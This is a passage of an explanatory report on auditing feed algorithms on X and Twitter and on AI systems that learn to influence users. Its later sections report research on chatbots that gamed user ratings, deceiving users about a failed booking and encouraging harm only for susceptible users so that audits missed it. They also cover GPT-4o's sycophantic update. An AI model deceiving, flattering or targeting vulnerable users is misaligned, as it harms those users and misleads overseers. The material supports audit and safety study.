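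### What X's algorithm promoted

The extension also shows how the two feeds differed. Posts in the algorithmic feed had on average 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. News organisations' posts made up 26.7% of the chronological feed and 11.3% of the algorithmic feed, while political activists' posts made up 21.5% and 27.3% respectively. Conservative posts were 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the algorithmic feed, and liberal posts were 32.0% and 33.0%. Liberal posts were still about twice as common as conservative ones in the algorithmic feed, partly because the sample had more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans.

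A real user's feed depends on years of following and liking, which makes it hard to isolate X's own contribution. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, avoided this problem by creating accounts whose politics they fixed in advance. They ran 1,120 of these accounts on X for 24 days, starting on election day, 5 November 2024, and had a language model decide what each account did.

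The researchers first wrote 14 personas. Each combined one of nine political types defined by the Pew Research Center, from "Faith and Flag Conservatives" to "Progressive Left", with an age, gender, race, education and home city drawn to resemble the population of platform users. They turned each persona into a prompt for OpenAI's GPT-4o and gave the same prompt to 80 accounts. Before the experiment, the model looked at the accounts X suggested and chose which to follow.

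Each account then held eight sessions a day, four on each feed, lasting about ten minutes each. For every post, the model received the text and the persona, then chose to like the post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. The prompt encouraged the model to respond actively to at least one in every five posts, so that X's algorithm had behaviour to learn from. Unlike the scripted accounts in the TikTok election audit, these accounts could react differently to a joke and an insult.

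Morosini and colleagues used language models to label the posts as political or polarising and an existing classifier to find toxic ones. They then calculated amplification, with the chronological feed as the baseline:

A = (r_algorithmic / r_chronological − 1) × 100%

Here r is the share of posts of a given kind in each feed, averaged over accounts.

| Kind of post | Share of chronological feed | Amplification (95% interval) | Left-leaning personas | Right-leaning personas |
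|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% (14.4 to 69.7) | +80.3% | −4.0% |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3% (23.7 to 41.6) | +36.9% | +25.8% |
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% (9.1 to 19.8) | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% (15.8 to 31.9) | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1% (−14.6 to 2.1) | −1.4% | −17.0% |

The large percentage increases for toxic posts are relative to a small starting share, so an increase of 39.2% raises it from 3.9% to about 5.4%. The share of right-leaning posts rose from 14.9% to about 18.4%, and X amplified them about equally for left-leaning and right-leaning personas. The share of left-leaning posts did not increase significantly for left-leaning personas and fell for right-leaning ones.

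The chronological feed is not a neutral baseline, because the agents had chosen whom to follow from X's suggestions. Any lean in those suggestions would appear in both feeds and cancel out in the ratio. Gauthier and colleagues found that people follow accounts they meet in the algorithmic feed, which creates the same problem. Both probably make the measured amplification smaller than X's full influence on what people see. The ratio also combines the effects of the algorithm ranking posts and adding posts from accounts the user does not follow.

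### Changing one visible signal

The main purpose of the agents was to measure something that audits of real users cannot. An estimand is the exact quantity that a study sets out to estimate, and here it is the difference in expected exposure when a user's behaviour stays fixed and one signal that the platform can see changes:

Δ(s₁, s₀) = E[Y | S = s₁, π] − E[Y | S = s₀, π]

Y is what the account sees, for example the share of toxic posts. S is the visible signal, and π is the rule for how the user reacts to posts, here the persona's prompt. Suppose 20 accounts with a progressive persona state an age of 25, and another 20 with the same persona state an age of 55. If toxic posts make up 4% of the first group's feeds and 5% of the second's, the estimated effect of stated age is one percentage point. A comparison of real 25-year-olds and 55-year-olds would mix X's response to their age with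 its response to everything they click on.

The design fixes the rule by which agents react to posts, but their reactions still depend on what X shows them. If X shows the "older" accounts more toxic posts on the first day, the agents react to those posts, X learns from the reactions, and the feeds may diverge further. Δ includes all of these effects, so it measures X's response over the whole period rather than a single ranking decision.

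Of each persona's 80 accounts, 20 kept signals matching the persona, 20 had a different location, 20 a different age and 20 a different gender. X receives a birth date at registration, but it would have to infer gender from the display name and location from the IP address. Nobody outside the company knows whether it does. If X ignores display names, the gender test will find no effect even if X would treat declared men and women differently.

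The outcome in this analysis was the share of a given type of post in the algorithmic feed minus its share in the chronological feed. Averaged over all personas, the signals made little difference. Two of 18 estimates were significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce about one. An older age increased the algorithmic feed's excess of toxic content by 0.80 percentage points, and a more urban location reduced its excess of polarising content by 1.60 points. Neither result remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

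An average near zero can hide effects that cancel out. When Morosini and colleagues estimated the effects for each persona separately, 26 of 252 were significant, about twice as many as expected by chance. For all six outcomes, joint tests rejected the hypothesis that the signals had no effect on any persona. X seems to respond to these signals, but in different directions for different kinds of user. Each group had only 20 accounts, too few to identify reliably which personas were affected, and Morosini and colleagues call this part of the audit exploratory.

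These differences are weak evidence of what the feed is optimised for, as with TikTok's gaming and food accounts. A ranker that optimises for engagement may have learned that older users click on different posts.

### Rumours and unreliable sources

Neither study checked whether the posts were true. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (Duskin, Schafer and colleagues, 2026) did check this for the 2022 US midterm elections, and it comes closest to measuring the spread of false beliefs. Its data run from 2 to 25 November 2022, just after Elon Musk bought Twitter and before he made most of his changes to it.

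The researchers created 20 accounts but lost two when Twitter restricted them. Each account started by following one Senate candidate. Twice a day, it then followed more users, chosen either from those retweeted by users it already followed or from Twitter's suggestions. By November, five accounts followed mostly left-leaning users, five mostly right-leaning users and eight a mixture. The accounts never liked or posted anything. Twice a day, a script recorded the first 50 tweets in each feed.

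Duskin and colleagues measured falsehood in two ways. They matched tweets against a collection covering 135 election rumours, such as the claim that marking a ballot with a Sharpie pen invalidates it. They also checked links against the Iffy list of unreliable sites, which Li and Gao used too.

| Accounts followed | Sessions with a rumour, chronological feed | Sessions with a rumour, algorithmic feed | Unreliable share of links, chronological feed | Unreliable share of links, algorithmic feed |
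|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly left-leaning | 2.5% | 0.4% | 3.8% | 9.0% |
| Mixed | 2.6% | 6.0% | 11.0% | 20.0% |
| Mostly right-leaning | 14.2% | 28.3% | 31.5% | 29.3% |

For accounts with right-leaning networks, the algorithm doubled the number of sessions that contained a rumour, from 34 to 68 of 240. The differences for the other groups were not significant. The accounts never engaged with a tweet, so Twitter must have chosen what to show them using other information, such as whom they followed.

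Right-leaning accounts met at least one link to an unreliable site in 92.5% of chronological sessions but only 27.1% of algorithmic ones, largely because the algorithm showed fewer links of every kind. These accounts saw 2,394 links in the chronological feed and 270 in the algorithmic feed, out of roughly 12,000 tweets in each. As a share of all links, unreliable sites were about equally common in both feeds for right-leaning accounts, and about twice as common in the algorithmic feed for the others. The number of unreliable links better measures users' exposure, while their share of all links is more informative about which links the algorithm favours.

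In the 2020 experiments at Meta, users saw fewer untrustworthy sources under Facebook's algorithm, but this result was not adjusted for the number of links. Duskin and colleagues add that a temporary measure by Meta may have caused the result.

A correction could count as exposure to a rumour, as in the TikTok study's check for false headlines. Only five accounts were right-leaning, and all of them used Twitter during the same few weeks. Whom an account followed affected its exposure to rumours more than which feed it used. Even in the chronological feed, right-leaning accounts were shown rumours more than five times as often as the others.

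### Whether engagement ranking could produce these results

Engagement ranking is enough to explain the toxic and divisive posts. Duskin and colleagues describe an experiment by Milli and colleagues (2025), who studied Twitter's ranking through a browser extension that users installed. The ranking amplified emotional posts that were more likely to disparage the political side the user opposed, but it did not confine users to ideological bubbles.

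Twitter's ranker included more than engagement terms, so a ranker with a known objective allows a cleaner test. Kellogg Insight's *Can we take the doom out of scrolling* describes such a test on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders design feeds. For eight weeks around the 2024 election, researchers randomly assigned 2,000 users to an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed or a feed that downranked the accounts that engagement ranking tends to overamplify. The engagement-based feed amplified toxic political posts and moralising, emotional posts about rival groups, according to Northwestern University's *Researchers found that 'diversifying' social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026). The feed's designers had not set out to promote such posts.

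Engagement ranking can also make people's beliefs less accurate, at least in a small artificial setting. Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen (2024), in *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*, first had 497 Americans vote up, vote down or pass on short posts about six topics. For three topics the answer was a matter of opinion. The other three were predictions that nobody could yet check, such as whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record. A further 995 people then stated their belief about each topic on a scale from 0 to 100, read three posts and stated their belief again. The researchers chose the posts by one of five rules:

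- at random;
- by total votes, up and down together;
- by upvotes from people on the reader's own political side, which the authors call personalised engagement ranking;
- by how evenly liberals and conservatives had upvoted them (bridging-based ranking);
- by upvotes from the other side plus passes from the reader's own side (intelligence-based ranking).

Once the outcomes were known, the researchers could calculate the change in a group's error:

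ΔCE = (T − B_after)² − (T − B_before)²

T is 100 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and B is the group's average belief. If the event did not happen and B rises from 50 to 60, the error grows from 2,500 to 3,600. Unlike the audits, this measure covers both what people believe and whether it is true.

Personalised engagement ranking led to less accurate and more polarised beliefs than any other rule, although readers found its posts the most insightful and gave them the most upvotes. A later version, *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (2026), reports the same pattern. By contrast, ranking by total votes improved the group's accuracy on the factual questions more than intelligence-based ranking, which was designed for accuracy, in 83% of comparisons. Personalised engagement ranking and total-vote ranking both reward engagement, so the effect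 on beliefs depends on whose engagement a ranker counts and whether it counts disapproval.

The experiment had only about 200 people per ranking rule. The researchers compared 10,000 groups of 100 drawn from them, but these groups overlap heavily, so they are not independent results. The effects also varied by topic, and according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form*, neither bridging-based nor intelligence-based ranking was better in every situation.

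The rightward lean of X's feed is harder to explain. Morosini and colleagues say that equal amplification of right-leaning posts for both sides looks like a general boost rather than personalisation. X could have deliberately favoured such posts, or conservative posts could have drawn more engagement in the weeks after Trump's victory. Anger could also contribute. Under the weights that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted like, whether the reply was hostile or friendly. The agents could not reply, but X may have predicted their replies from those of similar users.

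The timing suggests that the feed's rightward lean predates Musk. Before he bought the company, Twitter's researchers published a randomised experiment showing that the algorithm amplified right-leaning politicians and news outlets. Gauthier and colleagues collected their data about a year before Musk publicly endorsed Trump. X could still have deliberately boosted right-leaning content later, but a lean in the feed is not by itself evidence that it did.

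None of these studies had X's engagement predictions, so none could compare conservative and liberal posts with equal predicted engagement. Gauthier and colleagues recorded the political leaning, likes, reposts and comments of 268,532 posts from each feed, which makes a rough comparison possible. However, promotion by the algorithm would inflate those counts, as on TikTok. Official investigators of X may be able to make a better comparison because they can demand internal data.

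### Changes since the data were collected

The latest of these data are from November 2024. X has since changed its ranking, and the weight on a predicted reply is now less than half its 2023 value. If the other weights have not fallen in proportion, posts that provoke angry replies should now get a smaller boost than they did. The newer code that X has published is too incomplete to show whether the feed still leans to the right or still shows some users more rumours, so a new audit is needed.

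## Recommenders and chatbots that learn to influence simulated users

In the 2023 experiment, some people who switched on X's algorithm began to follow accounts it had shown them, which changed their later feeds. Changing users' behaviour in this way doesn't increase the reward of a ranker trained only on the next click, but it may increase the reward of one trained on clicks over weeks, because some people click more after they have changed. Outsiders can't watch a commercial recommender learn this, so researchers train recommenders and chatbots on simulated users, whose reactions they can control and record.

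### Steering a user for clicks

Suppose a recommender shows a user ten clips, one at a time, and its only reward is the number of clicks. The user clicks a science clip with probability 0.5 and a conspiracy clip with probability 0.3. Each conspiracy clip the recommender shows raises the probability of a click on the next one by 0.15, up to a maximum of 0.9, while science clips leave both probabilities unchanged.

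| Step | Chance of a click on a conspiracy clip | Expected clicks so far, conspiracy clips only | Expected clicks so far, science clips only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 2.10 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 3.00 | 2.50 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 7.50 | 5.00 |

Over three steps, steering the user towards conspiracy clips earns less than showing science. It pays from the fourth step, and over ten steps it earns half as much again. Whether the recommender learns to steer therefore depends on how far ahead its reward reaches:

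J = E[c₁ + γc₂ + γ²c₃ + … + γᴴ⁻¹c_H]

c is 1 if the user clicks at a given step and 0 otherwise, and H is the planning horizon, the number of steps that count. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, and values below 1 make later clicks count less than earlier ones. The table uses γ = 1. If the clips never ended, steering would give a higher discounted click total than not steering for any γ above about 0.61.

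This recommender optimises for engagement, and its reward contains nothing about conspiracy theories. Its first two choices still look like belief optimisation, because it shows conspiracy clips with a 0.30 and then a 0.45 chance of a click instead of a science clip with a 0.50 chance. From the third step on, the conspiracy clip is more likely to be clicked, so a ranker that considers only the next click would choose it too. An auditor who started watching then would see what looks like an ordinary engagement ranker. If auditors watch from the start, they can check for belief optimisation by giving the system a new user and a session of only three clips. A recommender that optimises for engagement and accounts for session length will show science clips, while one that optimises for belief will still show conspiracy clips.

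A ranker that counts only the next click can have the same effect on the user by accident, although it has no incentive to change her. If it sometimes shows a random clip to learn her tastes, two conspiracy clips are enough to raise the click probability to 0.60, and from then on it will rank them above other clips.

### Early work on hidden incentives

Engineers might try to remove the incentive by setting γ to zero. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that this can fail. A system scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve by predicting better or by making its users more predictable. The incentive to change users stays hidden if the training method gives the system no way to learn to act on it.

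To find out which methods reveal the incentive, they built a simple game. In each round the learner either defects, which gains it half a point now, or cooperates, which gains it a full point in the next round. A learner that counts only the current round should always defect, and with ordinary training it almost always did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, learners often cooperated. Past cooperation had raised their scores by the time the procedure compared them, so they were kept, although each learner was still rewarded only for the current round. Learners using Q-learning, a common method, kept cooperating in three of five runs even without this selection.

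Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Showing a user an article increased her interest in its topic, and users who disliked the top article came back less often. With population-based training, the recommender predicted clicks more accurately, and its users' interests changed faster and further. The researchers had programmed the simulated users to change in this way, so the experiment shows only that outer selection can strengthen such changes. They tried to prevent the strengthening by moving learners between separate groups of users, so that no learner could benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in the game but not in the news recommender.

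When a platform tests several versions of its ranker and launches the one with the most engagement, the test also acts as a selection process outside the ranker itself. If it runs long enough for users to change, a version that changes them in ways that increase engagement can win, even if its formula optimises only for the next click.

### Forecasting how a feed changes its users

An induced preference shift is a change in what users want that the recommender itself causes. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed that companies forecast such shifts before they launch a recommender. (Carroll also led the 2023 paper on the four dimensions of manipulation.)

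Their method starts with records of which items earlier recommenders offered and which ones users chose. A user's preferences at a given moment are a list of numbers, u, and her engagement with item x is the product xᵀu. She is more likely to choose items that engage her:

P(x | s, u) ∝ P(s = x) · exp(β xᵀu)

P(s = x) is how common the item is among those on offer, and a high β makes the user's choices more predictable. A neural network estimates each user's next preferences from her history, and training adjusts it until the choices it implies match the recorded ones. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the researchers let it offer items to this simulated user. They then draw a choice from the model, add the items and the choice to her history, and repeat.

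A forecast does not say which changes are bad. The researchers therefore chose two reference points that they regarded as fairly safe. One is the user's initial preferences, and the other is the preferences she would develop if a recommender showed her random items. They then ask how engaging the new recommender's items would have been to a user with those preferences. If a feed pleases only the user that it has itself created, it scores badly. Adding both scores to the training objective penalises such feeds:

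E[r(uₜ) + ν₁ r(u₀) + ν₂ r(uₜ at random)]

Here r(uₜ) is engagement under the user's actual preferences at step t, r(u₀) is the engagement the same items would get under her initial preferences, and the last term uses the preferences from the random feed. All three terms had equal weight in the experiments.

The simulated users began with similar tastes, but some tastes made their choices more predictable. A recommender could therefore increase engagement by shifting users toward those tastes.

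| Recommender | Engagement | Score under initial preferences | Score under random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts only the next step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Planning ahead raised engagement by 31%, but the original users would have found the resulting feed worthless. The penalty largely corrected this but reduced the planner's engagement by 30%. The paper calls that loss slight, though it might matter to a company that depends on advertising.

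The researchers obtained these results using the simulated users' true reactions. A company would have only the learned model, so they repeated the training and scoring with it. The model still ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one, but it overestimated the unpenalised recommender's combined score as 7.17, when the true figure was 3.36. An auditor relying on a model with this error would underestimate the harm most for the system they most need to catch.

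The reference points can also mislead. Under the user's initial preferences, the ten conspiracy clips in the earlier example would get 3.0 clicks and ten science clips would get 5.0. If the penalty and engagement have equal weight, steering still scores higher, at 10.5 to 10.0, and the penalty needs at least 1.25 times the weight of engagement to prevent it. The random feed is a worse reference point, because it would show conspiracy clips half the time and raise the chance of a click on them to about 0.85 by the tenth step. Under the resulting preferences, steering scores 6.1 and science 5.0, so the penalty term would reward steering.

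### Chatbots that single out susceptible users

A chatbot can learn to influence people without planning far ahead. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that already had safety training. In each round, the model held thousands of conversations, each one or two turns long, with another language model that played the users and rated its answers. Training then made highly rated answers more likely and badly rated ones less likely.

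The researchers chose four settings in which they expected trouble.

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the user |
| Booking a ticket when the booking tool fails | Not mentioning the error | To claim that the booking had succeeded, or to put the user off the trip |
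| Advice on trying something harmful | The user doing it and enjoying it | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Agreement with the user | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew stronger as training continued. It also appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters. The booking case is the clearest example of feedback training producing a false belief. The user cannot see that the booking failed, so she believes she has a ticket and rates the conversation highly. Nobody instructed the model to deceive her, and its reward is only her rating.

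Every simulated user in these runs was exploitable, which is unrealistic for therapy-like conversations because many people would rate honest advice more highly. The researchers therefore split the users in that setting into two groups. Background notes described one group as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the other as independent, and only the first group rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when the first group made up 2% of users, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This happened as long as something in the notes distinguished the two groups, even if the notes didn't call anyone gullible.

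This follows from the reward. The 2% give low ratings to a model that treats them well, and the other 98% give low ratings to one that encourages them, so a model must tell the two groups apart to get high ratings from both.

Behaviour like this is hard to find with random checks. If 2% of users are susceptible, an auditor who reads 100 randomly chosen conversations would expect two with susceptible users and would have a 13% chance of finding none. Standard tests did worse, because their questions lack the cues that trigger the behaviour. With the same share of susceptible users, the trained model scored no differently from the original model on public benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

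Two attempts to prevent the harm had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harm, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the data. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped. In the booking setting, however, the model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and more often nudged users away from booking, which an auditor looking only for false statements would have counted as a success.

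Williams and colleagues also had one trained model write out its reasoning before answering. The model almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, and it was often willing to deceive users for their supposed benefit. This resembles the planning that Carroll's 2023 paper counts as intent. But other research has found that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches an answer, so Williams and colleagues draw no firm conclusion.

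The experiment also suggests that the lesson of the ten clips does not always apply. When the researchers extended training to as many as ten steps, it became unstable and produced little more harm than one or two steps had. A long horizon matters if the system has to change people before it can gain reward, but if some people already reward bad answers, it can gain reward immediately.

### Models trained to win an audience

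Williams and colleagues designed their users to be exploitable. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, instead asked simulated people which of two messages they preferred. El and Zou's models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. The researchers instructed the models to be persuasive but to stay faithful to the source.

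For each source, a model wrote two messages and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 characters, who read both and chose one. The training then made the majority's choice more likely:

L = −E[log π(m* | a)]

Here a is the source, m* the winning message and π(m* | a) the probability that the model writes that message. The loss L falls as winning messages become more probable, whether or not they are true. In a second version, which the authors call text feedback, the model also learned to predict the characters' written comments on the messages. El and Zou trained two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in both ways. They then tested them on 1,024 new sources per task, with GPT-4o checking the messages for false claims and other problems. These are the results with text feedback:

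| Task | Model | Win rate against the untrained model | False claims before training | False claims after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Votes | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Votes | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media engagement | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media engagement | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

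A win rate of 50% is a tie. False claims rose in five of the six rows and fell in the last. Populist language in campaign statements also increased, from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama.

The paper's abstract makes these results sound more dramatic. It reports 188.6% more disinformation on social media, which is Qwen's rise from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts to 49. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing amounts to about three more pitches in 1,024. The abstract also combines results from different models. The 4.9% gain in vote share is Llama's, but the 22.3% rise in election disinformation reported with it is Qwen's. The sales gain and the rise in deceptive marketing both come from Llama, but from different training methods.

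"Disinformation" is also a strong word for what the check detected. In the election and social media tasks, it flagged any number that was missing from the source. One trained model wrote that a bombing in Pakistan had killed 80 people when the article gave the toll as at least 78. The check would miss a false accusation that contained no number, and it could flag a correct figure drawn from elsewhere. In the sales task, it looked for unfair or deceptive practices, such as calling a watch case silicone when the description did not mention the material.

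Invented claims were also too rare to explain most of the gains. On social media, Qwen's share of flagged posts rose by 3.1 points, which would account for less than half of its 7.5-point gain even if every additional flagged post had turned a certain defeat into a certain win. For Llama's sales pitches, the flagged share rose by 0.3 points and the gain was 5.9 points. The audiences must mostly have been responding to something else, perhaps style. The results suggest that competition can make a model less careful with facts, but they are weak evidence that the falsehoods persuaded anyone.

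El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models won again, and misrepresentation and populism rose again. But election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of dangerous behaviour fell slightly, whereas it had risen with the first audience. Three of the four trained models also invented fewer numbers on social media than before. El and Zou presented the work at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, but no independent team appears to have published a replication.

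### ChatGPT's withdrawn update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. It had trained the new version partly on feedback from real users. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night of 27 April to limit the damage and started restoring the previous version the next day.

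OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that several reward signals rate each answer during training, and that their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company's first explanation, quoted in Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

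OpenAI also relied on user approval when it decided to launch the new version. People in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. User ratings had helped to cause the problem, so a trial that measured user approval was unlikely to reveal it.

The case confirms part of what Williams and colleagues had found in simulation a few months earlier. Training on user ratings can make a chatbot more agreeable in harmful ways, and ordinary tests can miss this. The case doesn't show that the model singled out vulnerable users. OpenAI says that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse but that it has no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI's explanation of the cause is its own early assessment, not backed by an experiment that removes only the ratings signal. Nobody reported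 how many users came to hold false beliefs.

### What simulated users can prove

A simulation can prove that a training method will find a weakness if users have it. This disproves the claim that a system with no harmful instructions and a harmless-looking reward must be safe. These simulations don't measure how many real people have the weakness, because the researchers decided how the simulated users would behave. Krueger et al. and Carroll et al. wrote the rules for how their users changed, and Williams et al. told theirs what to reward. Williams et al. also chose 2% as the share of users with the weakness, so that figure isn't evidence of how common such people are among the users of a real chatbot.

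El and Zou's audience had more freedom, but it was one language model playing different characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and an actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. A language model may favour certain phrases because it would be likely to produce them itself. It also judges each message without looking anything up, whereas a real customer who finds that the supposedly silicone case is plastic can return it and leave a bad review. El and Zou suggest that training on feedback from real people might reduce fabrication for this reason.

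El and Zou tested one result on people. Participants chose between pitches from the trained and untrained Llama models, and preferred the trained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% the simulation had predicted. This is encouraging for the method, but the comparisons came from only 38 people and 49 products, and the significance test treats all 925 as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. El and Zou ran no such test for votes or social media, and the participants did not say whether they believed the pitches.

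Human experiments can fill some of these gaps. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found that language models instructed to argue for conspiracy theories raised real people's belief in them. The study does not show that a system rewarded only for engagement would learn to influence people this way. Testing that directly would mean repeatedly retraining a chatbot on real people who might follow its advice about drugs or violence. Williams and colleagues decided against such an experiment because of its cost and the ethical problems. A company could run a safer version by training on simulated users, predicting how much real users' beliefs about harmless topics will move, and then checking the prediction with a randomised trial.

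### Inspecting the training setup

Auditors of TikTok and X could only observe the finished feeds. An auditor with access to the training setup can alter the reward or the simulated users, retrain the system and see what changes. In the ten-clip example, she could set the 0.15 increase to zero. If the recommender then switches to science clips, the change in the user had been raising its reward. To distinguish engagement optimisation from belief optimisation, she could let the simulated user's belief in the conspiracy grow as before but keep the user's click rate fixed. An engagement recommender would no longer benefit from showing the conspiracy clips, but a belief recommender would still show them.

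The auditor should also establish how far into the future the system's reward extends. This depends partly on the discount factor, but a bonus for users who return next week also creates an incentive to change them. The procedure for choosing between versions can do the same, even if each version's reward counts only the next click. The auditor therefore needs the launch criteria and the length of the trials as well as the training code.

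For a chatbot, the most important question is what information the model has about the person who will rate it. A model with access to a user's profile or earlier conversations can learn to treat people differently. To test for this, the auditor can take requests from the training data, change only the user's background and compare the answers. She should use requests from the training data because Williams and colleagues found that general tests may lack the cue that triggers the behaviour. She is more likely to find a problem by reading the highest-rated conversations for each kind of user than by looking at an average over everyone. If the developer filtered out harmful conversations, the auditor should also check what the model learned to do instead.

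Comparing saved copies of the model from before and after feedback training shows whether that stage caused the behaviour. Human fact-checkers should assess a sample of answers from both copies without knowing which copy wrote each answer, since an automatic check for unsupported numbers misses most kinds of falsehood. Training each version several times would also show whether another training run gives the same result. El and Zou ran their automatic check three times on each model's messages, which shows only how consistent the check is.

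The auditor has to look for evidence of intention in the company's records. In the GPT-4o case, testers raised doubts before the launch, but these were mainly about tone and style. If internal messages at some company showed that staff had predicted that the model would give harmful advice and launched it anyway because ratings were high, an investigator could argue that the company knew what its reward would produce.

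## Chatbots trained to persuade

Williams and colleagues trained chatbots that learned to influence people because influence earned good ratings. Other researchers have optimised chatbots directly to change beliefs and tested them on real people. Because these researchers set the objective, an auditor can use their results to learn how optimising for belief change affects a chatbot's answers.

In the largest of these studies, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments in Britain between December 2024 and May 2025. Paid participants rated their agreement with a political position on a scale from 0 to 100, exchanged between two and ten messages with a language model instructed to argue for it, and then rated their agreement again. The persuasive effect is the difference between their average final rating and that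 of a control group who had no such conversation. The experiments covered 19 models and 707 positions. The paper reports 76,977 participants, but many people took part more than once, and the number of different people was 42,357.

### Choosing the most persuasive reply

Hackenburg and colleagues tried two kinds of persuasion post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, they trained a model on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment, so that it would imitate them. The other method used a reward model, a second model that scores replies. They trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations with known outcomes until it could predict from an unfinished conversation how far the person's opinion would move. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, the reward model scored them all, and the participant saw only the winner:

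a* = argmax R(h, aᵢ), for i = 1, …, k

Here h is the conversation so far, aᵢ is one of the k drafts and R is the predicted persuasion.

The gain depends on how much the drafts differ. If their scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best of 12 drafts scores on average 1.63σ above the mean, and the best of 20 scores 1.87σ above it. The eight extra drafts therefore add only 0.24σ, whereas doubling σ doubles the gain. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that commercial models produce more similar drafts, which may be why the method worked less well on them.

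With this method, the persuasive objective is outside the chatbot. A separate program scores the drafts and the system prompt supplies the position to argue for, so an inspector who examined only the chatbot's weights would find an ordinary language model. An audit therefore has to test the whole product as users encounter it. If the operator has stored the rejected drafts, an investigator can also compare them with the chosen ones to learn what the scorer rewards.

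### What made the models more persuasive

| Change | Gain in persuasion, in points | Effect without the change |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, open models | +2.32 | 7.3 |
| Reward model, commercial models | +0.63 | 9.8 |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence | +2.29 | 8.3 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | +1.59 | 10.6 |
| Information about the user | +0.43 | 8.5 |

The gain from computing power is an extrapolation from the models tested. Supervised fine-tuning added only 0.26 points, which could be due to chance.

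Of the eight prompts, the one telling the model to use facts and evidence worked best. The comparison prompt only told the model to be as persuasive as it could. Two techniques from political campaigning did worse than the comparison prompt. These were deep canvassing, which begins by drawing out the listener's own views, and moral reframing, which ties the position to the listener's values.

The largest difference was between two versions of GPT-4o. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, a bigger gain than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. OpenAI does not publish enough detail about its training methods to explain the difference. It may have come from changes meant to make the model more helpful, so a rise in persuasiveness does not prove that a developer optimised for persuasion.

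Small operators can use these methods too. In the study's July 2025 preprint, the reward model raised the persuasive effect of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model small enough to run on a good laptop, from about 6 points to 9. This made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

The small gain from personal information does not contradict Williams and colleagues' finding that a chatbot can learn to single out susceptible users, because the 0.43 points are an average over everyone. If a method added 20 points for 2% of people and nothing for the rest, its average gain would be 0.4 points. The experiments also concerned political opinions, and the researchers did not look for people who depended on the chatbot.

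### More claims and less accuracy

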